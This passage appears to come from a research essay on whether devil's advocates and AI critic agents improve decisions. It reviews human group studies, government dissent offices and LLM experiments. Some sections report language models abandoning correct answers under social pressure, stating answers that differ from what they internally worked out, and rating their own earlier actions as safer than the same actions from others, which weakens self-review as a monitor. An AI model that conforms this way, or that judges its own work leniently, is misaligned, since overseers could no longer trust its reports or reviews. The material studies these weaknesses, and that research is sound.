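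A larger experiment measured the decisions themselves. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three students choose one of four candidates as a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student's sheet listed only some of these attributes, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each of the others. The task was therefore a hidden profile, like those in the Munich experiment.

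The researchers asked each student for a preference and used the answers to form the groups, so nobody had to pretend to disagree. They also ran a comparison condition in which every member saw all the information.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different, but all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
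| Different, with one member right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 54%. One unanimous group chose its pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups found the solution about equally often whether one member disagreed with the other two (44%) or all three disagreed with each other (43%).

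Having someone who is right helps a group a lot, which is not surprising. The benefit of disagreement when everybody is wrong is more interesting but less certain, since it was only just statistically significant. In the original hidden-profile experiment, from 1985, groups with two opposing camps did no better than groups that agreed (12% against 24%). Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argue that the earlier experiment had not reliably created the disagreement it meant to test. But they did not form their own groups fully at random, because they had to use whichever students preferred the best candidate, and those students may simply have been better judges.

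The Munich students argued for options whether or not they believed in them, and they almost never found the hidden answer, even as they learned to share more facts. The comparison is rough because the tasks and groups were different. But perhaps people have to actually disagree about the answer before they use the facts to test it.

### Where assigned dissent still helped

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting resources into a losing course of action. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and in some groups assigned one member to be devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's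 advocate.

So assigned dissent can help when a group already has doubts. A devil's advocate may make it easier for someone who disagrees to keep arguing, though the experiment doesn't show that this happened. The result suggests consulting an AI critic when the actor is already torn between options, which is roughly what the selective agent built by Park and colleagues does. It also suggests that a critic will be least effective when the actor is confident and wrong.

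Nemeth makes one exception to her scepticism about role-play. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides which stock to buy, it requires a long memo on why the decision is wrong. Someone spends several days writing the memo and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth told Schlitz that this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. It's a single case with no comparison, but it raises a difficulty for the view that dissent works because the dissenter believes it, since the memo's author doesn't start out believing that the purchase is a mistake. If the memo works, it's presumably because of the effort, the detail and the questioning, all of which a designer can build into an AI critic.

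### Sincerity and independence

Authentic dissenters tend to have two advantages that are easy to confuse. They are sincere, meaning that they believe what they argue, and they are often independent, meaning that they make different mistakes from the person they criticise or know different things. A deputy who learned the business from her boss may sincerely object to his plan and still share most of his blind spots. A consultant paid by the board to criticise the plan may not believe the criticism, but may be the only person at the meeting who knows that the supplier is about to go bankrupt.

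Nemeth's experiments show that a dissenter's sincerity, or at least whether the role was assigned, affects how much new thinking an objection provokes. The pilot experiment bears on independence. Nobody in it was pretending, and information was spread across members in the same way in every group except those that saw everything. The groups differed in whether their members had reached different conclusions, and the biggest improvement came when one of those conclusions was right. The 2002 study with managers can't separate sincerity from independence, because its real dissenters had both while its devil's advocates need not have had either.

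For an agent that has to get things right, independence therefore looks more important. Sincerity may still affect whether anyone listens.

### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Research on humans shows that people discount dissent when they know it is staged. An AI critic's dissent is also staged, because a developer wrote a prompt telling it to object, so the actor might discount it too.

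Staged dissent is less effective than authentic dissent, but groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry still usually made better decisions than groups that sought consensus. People also don't seem to resent staged dissent from a machine. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) added an AI devil's advocate to the online discussions of 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. It posted a counterargument about every eight messages, and a separate component checked that it wasn't repeating itself. Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale overall, and from 4.08 to 4.96 among junior members. Participants' sense that it was safe to speak up didn't change significantly. These are self-reports, so they are weak evidence that the decisions improved.

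Whether an AI critic's dissent is staged depends on its prompt. *When Roles Fail* (2026) had language models argue for charitable and critical readings of political statements. One contradicting fact was enough to make the charitable advocate give up its role. Claude tended to switch sides, while Mistral's model stopped advocating. Facts in a statement's favour had much less effect on the critical advocate. This suggests that a model told to criticise may keep criticising when the facts are against it, which would make its objections poor evidence. Objections from a critic that is allowed to approve the plan are better evidence, because it could have approved the plan instead.

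It is less clear whether a language model can hold a view, but there is some relevant evidence. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) surrounded models with scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer and examined the models' internal activity as they answered. Models that gave in to the majority still represented the intermediate fact that led to their original answer. They also represented the fact behind the majority's answer, so this isn't clear evidence of a hidden conviction, but it does show that what a model states can differ from what it has worked out.

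A cruder test needs no access to a model's internals. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured an agent's private view by asking it the same question separately and telling it that nobody would see the answer. A developer could similarly ask a critic, outside its role, whether the plan is sound, and forward only the objections it repeats. An objection would then be "sincere" in a modest, practical sense if the critic would also raise it without being told to object.

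The argument also depends on AI actors responding to assigned dissent as people do. The closest evidence comes from experiments that keep an objection the same and change only who supposedly made it.

### What a label changes

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, asked models yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. After answering once, each model either reconsidered by itself or learned that another assistant, sometimes described as a specialist in the field, disagreed. The dissenter gave no reasons. GPT-4o mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when it was described as a specialist.

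The best-controlled version of the test gave both dissenters the same two-sentence argument, so the prompts differed only in how they described the source. The specialist label made three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, reverse their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the average effect was only 2 points. Stating doubt about the source could have a larger effect than the label. When the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's reversals fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. A developer who introduces the critic with a modest disclaimer may therefore remove most of its influence.

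Arguments seem to matter more than labels. Adding a rationale to the specialist's disagreement raised reversals by 13 to 36 points across five models, although the length of the prompts also changed, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. The models were also fairly easy to persuade of the wrong answer. In one version with arguments, GPT-4o mini started at 91.8% correct. It then fixed 70% of its mistakes but changed 27.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by almost 20 points.

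An actor may also treat human and machine critics differently. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that four models followed answers labelled as coming from human experts more readily than answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong. Honestly labelling a critic as an AI could therefore reduce its influence.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, worked out how to separate the effect of a label from the effect of what an agent already believes. They looked at cases where an agent disagreed with a peer. Conformity is how often the agent then adopts the peer's answer, and obstinacy is how often it keeps its own. In their model,

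$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{\text{total}}$$

Here each α is how strongly the agent already leaned towards that answer, each *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it, and the total is the sum of every α and *w*. Suppose α is 6 for the agent's own answer, 3 for the peer's and 1 for something else. If *w* is 1 for both the agent's label and the peer's, the total is 12, and the agent keeps its answer 7 times in 12 and switches to the peer's 4 times in 12. If *w* is 5 for the peer's label instead, the total is 16, and the agent keeps its answer 7 times in 16 and switches to the peer's 8 times in 16. The agent now sides with the peer more often than with itself, although nobody has given it a new reason to.

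Removing the labels makes the two weights equal. When Choi and colleagues did this with Qwen-32B on a set of exam questions, the gap between conformity and obstinacy fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The peers were copies of the same model, so the agent had no good reason to favour them. In most tests, the labels made agents follow their peers too readily rather than discount them. Mistral-7B was an exception on school arithmetic, where it kept its own answers too often.

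None of these experiments tested what happens when the actor is told that the critic was ordered to object, so it is still unknown whether models discount staged dissent in particular. The results do show that the description of a source can lead models to give it more or less weight. Any discount for staged dissent would probably depend on the model and the wording, and a developer might be able to remove it by deleting a sentence from the prompt.

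### When the critic is the same model

Using one model as both actor and critic is inexpensive, but it makes the critic less independent. It can still help, because models often fail to use what they know when they review their own work. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply and measured how often the model then reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is the proportional drop in this success rate when the error is in the model's own reply. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%.

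Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these mistakes. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data, since ordinary training examples almost never show anyone making an error and then fixing it.

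These were planted errors, however. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognize them. Relabeling a mistake can lead a model to use knowledge it already has, but can't supply what it lacks.

Shared mistakes also make a critic's verdicts less reliable. Suppose that critic A from the earlier example is a copy of the actor, and so misses half of the bad plans it would otherwise have caught. Over 100 plans, 20 of them bad, it objects to 9 bad ones and 8 good ones, so an objection still raises the chance that a plan is bad from 20% to 53%. But 11 of the 83 plans it lets through are bad, or 13%, compared with 3% for the original critic. An actor should still take such a critic's objections seriously, but it should rely much less on the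 critic's approval.

A critic can also go easy on its own work because of where that work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears in their own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action in a new conversation. Merely telling a model that it wrote something has little effect. This suggests a simple precaution: show the critic the plan in a new conversation instead of asking the actor a follow-up question. Developers also need to test the critic on work it has just produced. The leniency often disappears when models judge work by people or other models, so testing a critic on that work can make it look more reliable than it will be in use.

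### Disagreement inside a single chain of thought

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and parts of it read like an argument. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with more than 8,000 problems. They used another model to label passages containing questions and answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, or attempts to reconcile them. QwQ-32B showed all four behaviours far more often than a comparable model without reasoning training, even after allowing for the length of the text. The share of answers with conflicts between perspectives was about 29 percentage points higher. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about hatred, it proposed "deep-seated" in one line and objected in another that the original didn't say that.

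To test whether such exchanges help, Kim and colleagues strengthened an internal feature in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it worked on arithmetic puzzles. The feature is active when people in a conversation express surprise, as in "Oh!". Each puzzle required combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 (one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4). Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's reasoning included more self-questioning and changes of perspective. Pushing the feature the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

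This challenges the view that dissent works only if somebody means it. A chain of thought has no sincere dissenter, and its "voices" have the same training and information, yet more disagreement was associated with better answers. The arguing itself may not be what helps. Strengthening the feature also made the model verify its steps much more often, and a model that checks its arithmetic will do better whether or not the text sounds like a conversation. The separate perspectives are also partly an interpretation, since another model divided the text into speakers.

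In the same research, small models rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question themselves and shift perspective without being told to. This training shapes both the objections in a chain of thought and the responses to them, so if noticing a mistake and fixing it leads to a right answer, the model learns to do both. By contrast, an actor that is given a separate critic only after training has had no practice responding to the critic's objections.

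A chain of thought can't contain a fact the model has no access to. An agent that argues with itself about Friday's meeting may spot that it has miscounted the guests, but it won't discover that one of them is on leave unless some part of the system checks the calendar.

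## How standing dissent becomes routine in organisations

The benefit of built-in dissent didn't fade in short laboratory experiments, but governments have kept official dissenters for years at a time, and their experience is less encouraging.

Dissent has become routine when an organisation follows its procedure for objections and records them, but its decisions don't depend on them. One test is whether a better objection could have changed the decision. Suppose a minister reads a memo against a new dam, finds that it badly overstates the cost, and approves the dam. She has weighed the dissent and rejected it, and an accurate memo might have stopped her. But if she would have approved the dam whatever the memo said, the dissent was routine, even if she read every page.

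Organisations can also suppress dissent, so that people keep their objections to themselves or suffer for voicing them. This was common in Washington during the Vietnam War. Hughes's *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* describes officials who were "hawks by day and doves by night". Alexander George's *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) cites a report that the White House shut Vice-President Hubert Humphrey out of its inner councils for months after he argued against bombing North Vietnam.

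### Vietnam's in-house doubter

From late 1964 until he left office in September 1966, George Ball, the State Department's second-ranking official, told President Johnson and his senior advisers that the United States couldn't win the Vietnam War and should get out. No one was required to answer him formally, but Johnson kept including him in discussions and regularly asked him to speak.

Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, calls this the domestication of dissenters. He worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House in those years. In his account, Ball's colleagues "warmly institutionalized" him as the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak as the war escalated. The escalation went ahead, but Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel they had given his side a full hearing.

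Ball remembered it differently in a 1971 interview, the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training's *Under Secretary George Ball*. He denied that he had been playing a part, and pointed out that he had dictated his first long memo at home at three or four in the morning. According to Ball, President Johnson knew the memos well enough to challenge him on particular pages from memory. Two or three times Johnson ended a meeting by siding with Ball against his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, but a couple of weeks later, as events moved on and pressure grew, the government took the disputed step anyway.

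Both men had reasons to remember it as they did. Ball stayed in office for two years while opposing the war, which is easier to defend if the president was listening, and Thomson was partly guessing at how Ball felt. But the details Ball gives don't fit an empty ritual. The American Conservative adds that Bill Moyers, Dean Acheson and Clark Clifford credited Ball and his memos with turning them against the war. Johnson probably did weigh Ball's arguments in individual meetings, even though they never changed the policy's direction.

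Part of the trouble was that Ball had to defeat every proposal to escalate. Supporters of escalation could bring back a rejected proposal two weeks later, but troops were much harder to bring back once they had gone. Ball's case also became less persuasive as the commitment grew, because people could reply that it was too late to get out. An AI critic is in a similar position if the actor can keep proposing an irreversible step after the critic has objected to it.

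Ball also wrote his memos himself, without staff, while McNamara had the Pentagon's staff. George proposed a system called multiple advocacy, in which the executive ensures that each serious option has an advocate and compensates for differences in the advocates' resources. He doubted the value of lone devil's advocates, and cited Johnson's former press secretary, George Reedy, as another insider who thought they achieved little. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later article that draws on three decades of research, is less critical, concluding that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity despite serious difficulties in putting it into practice.

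### The office that American intelligence never set up

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, a joint report by the American intelligence agencies had called major hostilities unlikely. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, accepted that the agencies had gone wrong more in interpreting the facts than in collecting them. He wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. His staff tried a devil's advocate three times, once on a paper about détente with the Soviet Union, and spent most of 1974 studying how to make the role permanent.

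Most of the managers consulted opposed a permanent devil's advocate office. Some thought the role pushed a person to increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knew it was a role. One asked what anybody could do with the devil's advocate's conclusion, other than tell policymakers to worry about it. George Carver, who oversaw the officers responsible for the main estimates, agreed that near-unanimous papers needed special care, but objected that a permanent office seemed to imply that majorities are always wrong.

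The proposal that reached Colby in February 1975 took account of these complaints. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. The officer would follow the paper from start to finish, and the director would get a written report when a mistake could do serious damage. Colby seems never to have acted on it. The agencies therefore ran a few experiments but had no standing devil's advocate whose objections had to be answered.

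This case suggests why organisations so often end up with weak dissent offices, though it can't show how such an office decays, because none existed. According to the staff study, the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect. The CIA did create a unit for unconventional analysis, the Red Cell, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its job was to provoke thought, and it left authoritative assessments to others.

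A critic can be influential without being good. In 1976, three teams of outsiders competed with government analysts to assess the Soviet Union. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts. The team on Soviet objectives, a much vaguer subject, wrote a long polemic against the analysts, which soon leaked. This dissent was not routine, but it gave American intelligence officers a lasting example of politicised analysis.

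### Four warnings in September 2023

Israel's military intelligence has long had a devil's advocate unit, whose job is to question the prevailing assessment. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the unit's head gave four warnings in the three weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. He wrote to all the senior decision-makers in the army and government on 21 and 26 September. He also spoke at an annual strategy session on the 26th and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence the next day.

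The accepted view was that Hamas wanted quiet. The officer argued that it would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. On this account, his warnings reached the right people through the proper channels, and nobody suppressed them. The report does not mention any reply to the warnings or any duty to reply.

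But this account relies on a letter the officer wrote that December, so it gives only his side. His argument, as he summarised it, gave strategic reasons for expecting a confrontation but no place, date or method of attack, so a commander at the border couldn't tell from it what to do differently. Soldiers watching that border had reported signs of an attack, but the army misread or ignored them. A warning that drew on those reports might have been harder to dismiss.

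### The State Department's duty to reply

In April 1970, some 250 US State Department employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. Kopp writes in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* that President Nixon's impulse was to fire them. The department resisted, and then created the Dissent Channel, through which employees can send objections in confidence to senior officials, who must respond. According to Nextgov's *Government gets a pat on the back for encouraging internal dissent* (2016), the rules also protect dissenters from reprisals, and the most effective can win an annual award.

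The first message came in April 1971 from the consulate in Dacca, now the capital of Bangladesh. The staff wanted Washington to speak out against the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis, and the consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed their message. It had no effect on policy. Washington recalled Blood and his career suffered, so this was as much a case of punished dissent as of routine dissent. The dissenters also couldn't answer one of the main reasons for the policy, because nobody had told them that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in secret contacts with China.

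Employees have since sent hundreds of messages, about ten a year on average, and Kopp says that only a handful affected policy. The channel is for disagreements that ordinary discussion has failed to resolve, and the Foreign Service Journal (2023) points out that it is only one of many ways to dissent at the department. If the most persuasive objections succeed earlier, the channel will mostly receive less persuasive ones, so a low success rate is partly to be expected.

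### How objections lose their force

Some dissenters become too predictable. Johnson would turn to Ball and ask for the case against a proposal, "because I know you will". He is said to have greeted Moyers, another doubter, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". When an objection is certain, listeners learn nothing from the fact that it was made, which is the extreme case of critic B's problem. The reasons for the objection may still be excellent, but people have to keep listening to find out.

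Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil’s Advocates* describes the same problem at the Federal Reserve in the 1970s. Henry Wallich, a governor who was often alone in worrying about inflation, complained that his repeated dissents had become ineffective. Nobody had assigned him to object, so predictability alone may be enough to make dissent lose its influence. Some leaders respond by rotating the role of devil's advocate, which keeps any one person from becoming tiresome but makes it harder to learn whose objections are usually right.

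Listeners may also assume that someone is objecting only because it is their job. Ball believed that after a newspaper columnist revealed his memo against the war, the White House spread the word that he was only presenting the other side as an institutional duty. That story would have made a sincere dissenter look like an assigned one, and Nemeth found that assigned dissenters have less effect. The Israeli officer may have had the same difficulty. According to an abstract in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, the role involves contradicting the prevailing view, "sometimes artificially", so anyone who got his notes in September could have wondered whether he believed them.

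An objection is also easy to ignore when the decision can go ahead before anyone answers it. The Dissent Channel requires officials to reply, but it doesn't require them to delay the policy until they do. In Israel, the people who received the warnings could leave the army's plans unchanged without deciding that the warnings were wrong.

Finally, people may take the existence of a dissenter as proof that they have dealt with the doubts. The evidence for this is mostly Thomson's impression that hearing Ball out eased his colleagues' consciences. Thomson also saw doubters assigned to reassure the public. One White House colleague who doubted the war spent three quarters of his time on public relations for it, including meetings with delegations of protesters.

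In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, Claver credits the role with strengthening decision-makers' confidence in intelligence. He holds the post himself, so he is not a neutral judge, though he may be right about his own office. But a review should raise confidence only if it would have caught a serious mistake. If the objections never change anything, the extra confidence is unjustified, and the organisation may be worse off than it would be without a devil's advocate.

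### A structure kept for show

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a more general version of this problem, which they called decoupling. Organisations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders expect a well-run organisation to have them. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organisation can separate the two, so that both continue and nobody looks closely at whether one affects the other. This doesn't require cynicism, and the people who run the procedure may believe in it completely.

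Hannah Gurman, who wrote a book on dissent at the State Department, gives a similar explanation in a remark that Kopp quotes. She says the channel let the department formally encourage dissent while "deflating the most serious threat posed by internal dissenters", that of rejecting the policy in public. On this view, the channel can change very little and still be useful to the department, which would explain why it has lasted.

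In the year Washington recalled Blood, the diplomats' professional association gave him an award for constructive dissent. Secretary of State William Rogers presided at the ceremony, although Kissinger said Rogers had thought it outrageous that his diplomats were writing petitions.

Ball's case only partly fits this pattern. The story that dissent was his institutional duty was convenient after the leak, but Johnson seems to have argued with him seriously in private. A developer who adds a critic to an agent partly to reassure customers can expect some pressure towards decoupling, because it is much easier to show that a critic exists than that it makes a difference.

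### Are these failures picked in hindsight?

People remember Ball and the Israeli officer because Vietnam and 7 October were disasters. People rarely write about officials who ignored a warning that turned out to be false.

A devil's advocate unit that disputes every official assessment gives no indication of which ones are wrong. Suppose it disputes all 50 assessments and five turn out to be wrong. An inquiry into each failure will find that the unit warned of it and was ignored, but only 10% of the assessments it disputed were wrong, the same rate as for all assessments. A second unit that disputes only eight of the 50, four of which are wrong, deserves far more attention, even though it misses one of the failures.

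The September warnings alone therefore can't show that the Israeli unit was worth heeding, because that depends on how often it had predicted attacks that never came. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* gives another example in the unit's favour, from the 2006 war in Lebanon. Naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had missiles that could hit a ship. The devil's advocate disagreed and pointed to reports that Hezbollah had Iranian ones. An Israeli ship sailed with its anti-missile system off, and a missile killed four people. This case is also well known because it ended badly, and it shows that the devil's advocate was right, but not that anyone heeded it. However, the navy could have checked this objection against the reports without relying on the unit's record.

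Hindsight is less of a problem for the other two cases. Kopp's figures for the Dissent Channel cover every message, whether or not events proved it right. The American managers gave their reasons for resisting a devil's advocate before anyone could know what one would have caught or missed.

An unreliable warning can also justify a small precaution. Suppose a doubtful report raises the chance of a missile attack to only 2%, but a hit would cost 100 times as much as switching on the ship's defences. If the defences would stop the missile, switching them on is worth it because the expected saving is twice the cost. Similarly, even if Israeli commanders were justified in still believing that Hamas wanted quiet, they should have looked again at the reports from the border.

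### What records would settle it

An organisation can tell whether it is ignoring a dissenter out of habit or for good reason only if it recorded the objections before it knew the outcome. It should keep every objection, including the embarrassing ones, in a form specific enough to score. For example, "Hamas will soon start a confrontation" would need a deadline and a probability. The scores would show how much weight the objector deserved.

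The organisation also needs to record how decision-makers respond to objections. They could write down their plan before they read an objection, then note whether the objection changed the plan or their estimate of the risk, or led them to ask for more information. If they reject the objection, they should give their reasons and say what evidence would have changed their minds before they go ahead.

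As with an AI actor's uptake, the most important test is whether the response varies with the quality of the objection. If strong and weak objections get the same polite reply and the same result, the dissent has become routine, even if most of the objections were wrong. The Dissent Channel is a natural place to look for this pattern because officials must answer every message.

Even complete records would leave some doubt about the effect of Ball's memos, because nobody can rerun 1965 without them. A developer can run that comparison with an AI agent by giving it the same decision many times, with a sound critique, a bad one or none, and counting how often its action changes.

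## Whether AI actors act on criticism that is correct

Correct criticism can still fail to improve an agent's work. The critic has to find the fault, the actor has to act on the critique, and the repair has to work. The agent's final success rate doesn't show which of these steps failed, so a developer may spend months making the critic more accurate when the actor is ignoring its critiques.

Suppose an actor produces 100 wrong drafts. The critic catches 80 of them, the actor acts on 60 of those critiques, and 48 of the repairs work:

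$$100 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 \times 0.80 = 48$$

A better critic that caught 90 faults would lead to 54 repairs. Raising uptake from 75% to 95% instead would lead to about 61, more than the 60 this actor would make at 75% uptake with a critic that caught every fault.

A critic that catches faulty drafts will also object to some correct ones. Suppose it objects to 40 of 400 correct drafts, and the actor changes 30 of those and spoils 20. If the actor also repairs 48 faulty drafts, the net gain is 28. If the actor starts accepting 95% of all objections, right or wrong, it repairs 61 drafts and spoils 25, for a net gain of 36. But if the developer makes the critic harsher so that it catches 90 faulty drafts, and it now objects to 80 correct ones, the actor repairs 54 and spoils 40. The net gain falls to 14, half the original, even though the critic catches more faults.

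### The three steps in real systems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tracked the outcome of every objection. A small Gemini model answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Either a copy of that model or gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, then reviewed the answers.

| | Copy of the actor as critic | gpt-oss-20b as critic |
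|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48 | 48 |
| Critic objected | 41 | 27 |
| Actor changed its answer | 32 | 24 |
| New answer was right | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers | 52 | 52 |
| Critic objected | 18 | 1 |
| Actor changed its answer | 3 | 0 |
| New answer was wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Net gain | 6 | 12 |

The copy found far more of the errors but led to fewer repairs. The actor changed its answer after 78% of the copy's objections to wrong answers and only 17% of its objections to right ones. This gap may reflect good judgement, but it could also appear if the actor just reworked each problem, since it is more likely to reach the same answer again if that answer was right. The percentages also come from small numbers of cases, and the difference in final accuracy between the two critics was not statistically significant.

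Uptake of criticism varied much more in *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which tested one model, gpt-oss-120b, in two designs. In one, a reviewer sent its objections to a separate solver. In the other, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. The reviewer's warnings of an error were correct more often than the peers' (86% against 64%), but useful criticism changed the solver's next answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% among the peers. The peers also solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%).

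The designs differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The peers generated about 50% more text, and the unanimity rule blocked an answer while any of them objected to it. Yang and colleagues also tried two changes to the lone-reviewer design. Making the solver acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, while putting the critique directly into the solver's working context closed part of the gap. Developers who want actors to act on criticism should therefore be wary of measuring acknowledgements, since an actor can acknowledge an objection and keep its answer.

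Interrupting an agent that acts over many steps can also derail work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. The critic ranked a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. As with Reitich's corrections and corruptions, the critic helps only if it saves more runs than it ruins.

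On one question-answering benchmark, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate with the critic fell from 64% to 38.5% at best, while GLM-4.7's was unchanged at the best setting. The critic helped on ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, where a small Qwen model failed 89% of the time in a pilot. It turned about 12% of the failures into successes and about 56% of the successes into failures, but because failures were more common, the net gain was between four and five percentage points. Gains in the full test were smaller, up to 2.8 points. This critic gave no reasons, so the agents had little to act on beyond a signal that something was probably wrong.

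### A critic that has seen the answer

In all of these experiments, an actor can seem to resist criticism when the advice is bad. A critic may correctly judge that an answer is wrong but misidentify the mistake. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this problem in *Feedback Friction* by showing the critic the correct answer.

The actor attempts a problem, and if it fails, it receives feedback and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Each time it sees all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The feedback comes in three grades. The weakest is only a notice that the answer is wrong. For the middle grade, the actor's own model sees the correct answer and writes feedback. For the strongest, GPT-4.1 mini does the same. On some tasks, the feedback model also sees a worked solution. It is told not to reveal the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it appears anyway.

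The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the graduate-level GPQA), and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16. The actors were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. All date from early 2025 or slightly before.

Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, which is the accuracy an actor would reach if it incorporated all the feedback it received. The target can be below 100% because it allows for faulty feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points short of it on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Both versions of Claude became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model got above 20% in base 16. Better feedback helped, with Llama 4 Maverick reaching 73.3% on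 AIME with the strongest grade of feedback, 26.7 points more than with the weakest.

Another model, o4-mini, then sorted the problems that Claude still hadn't solved on four of the tasks. This is the share it put down to resistance to feedback:

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
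| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the other errors came from faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time.

The percentages in this table describe only the errors left at the end, so they don't show that Claude rejects most correct criticism. An actor could accept nearly every critique and still score 100% if its one remaining error came from rejecting a correct critique. Some of the totals must be tiny. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and 85.7% is what six errors out of seven would give.

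Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. First, they slightly raised the temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, in each round. This produced more varied answers but few extra correct ones. They then also had the model generate 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Repeating old answers therefore explains some of the shortfall.

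The same paper tested several possible causes of this resistance and found little support for them. Neither an actor's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject, estimated from Wikipedia page views, predicted how much it would improve. Harder problems didn't produce more resistance, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The models also didn't get stuck on the same questions. On GPQA, all three Llama models failed on only 2 of the 29 questions that at least one of them got wrong. These tests used Llama models and looked for simple correlations, so they are evidence against the obvious explanations but don't settle the question for other models.

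One of the published examples of resistance is debatable. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution, and chose wheat because of Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback hinted that an earlier cereal was the real catalyst but couldn't name it. Scout repeated its answer and its reason. The answer key has a different crop, but a standard account of the Green Revolution begins with Borlaug's wheat, and the feedback offered no evidence against it. An actor that keeps its answer in that situation may be justified in disregarding the feedback.

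### A critic that can state the fix

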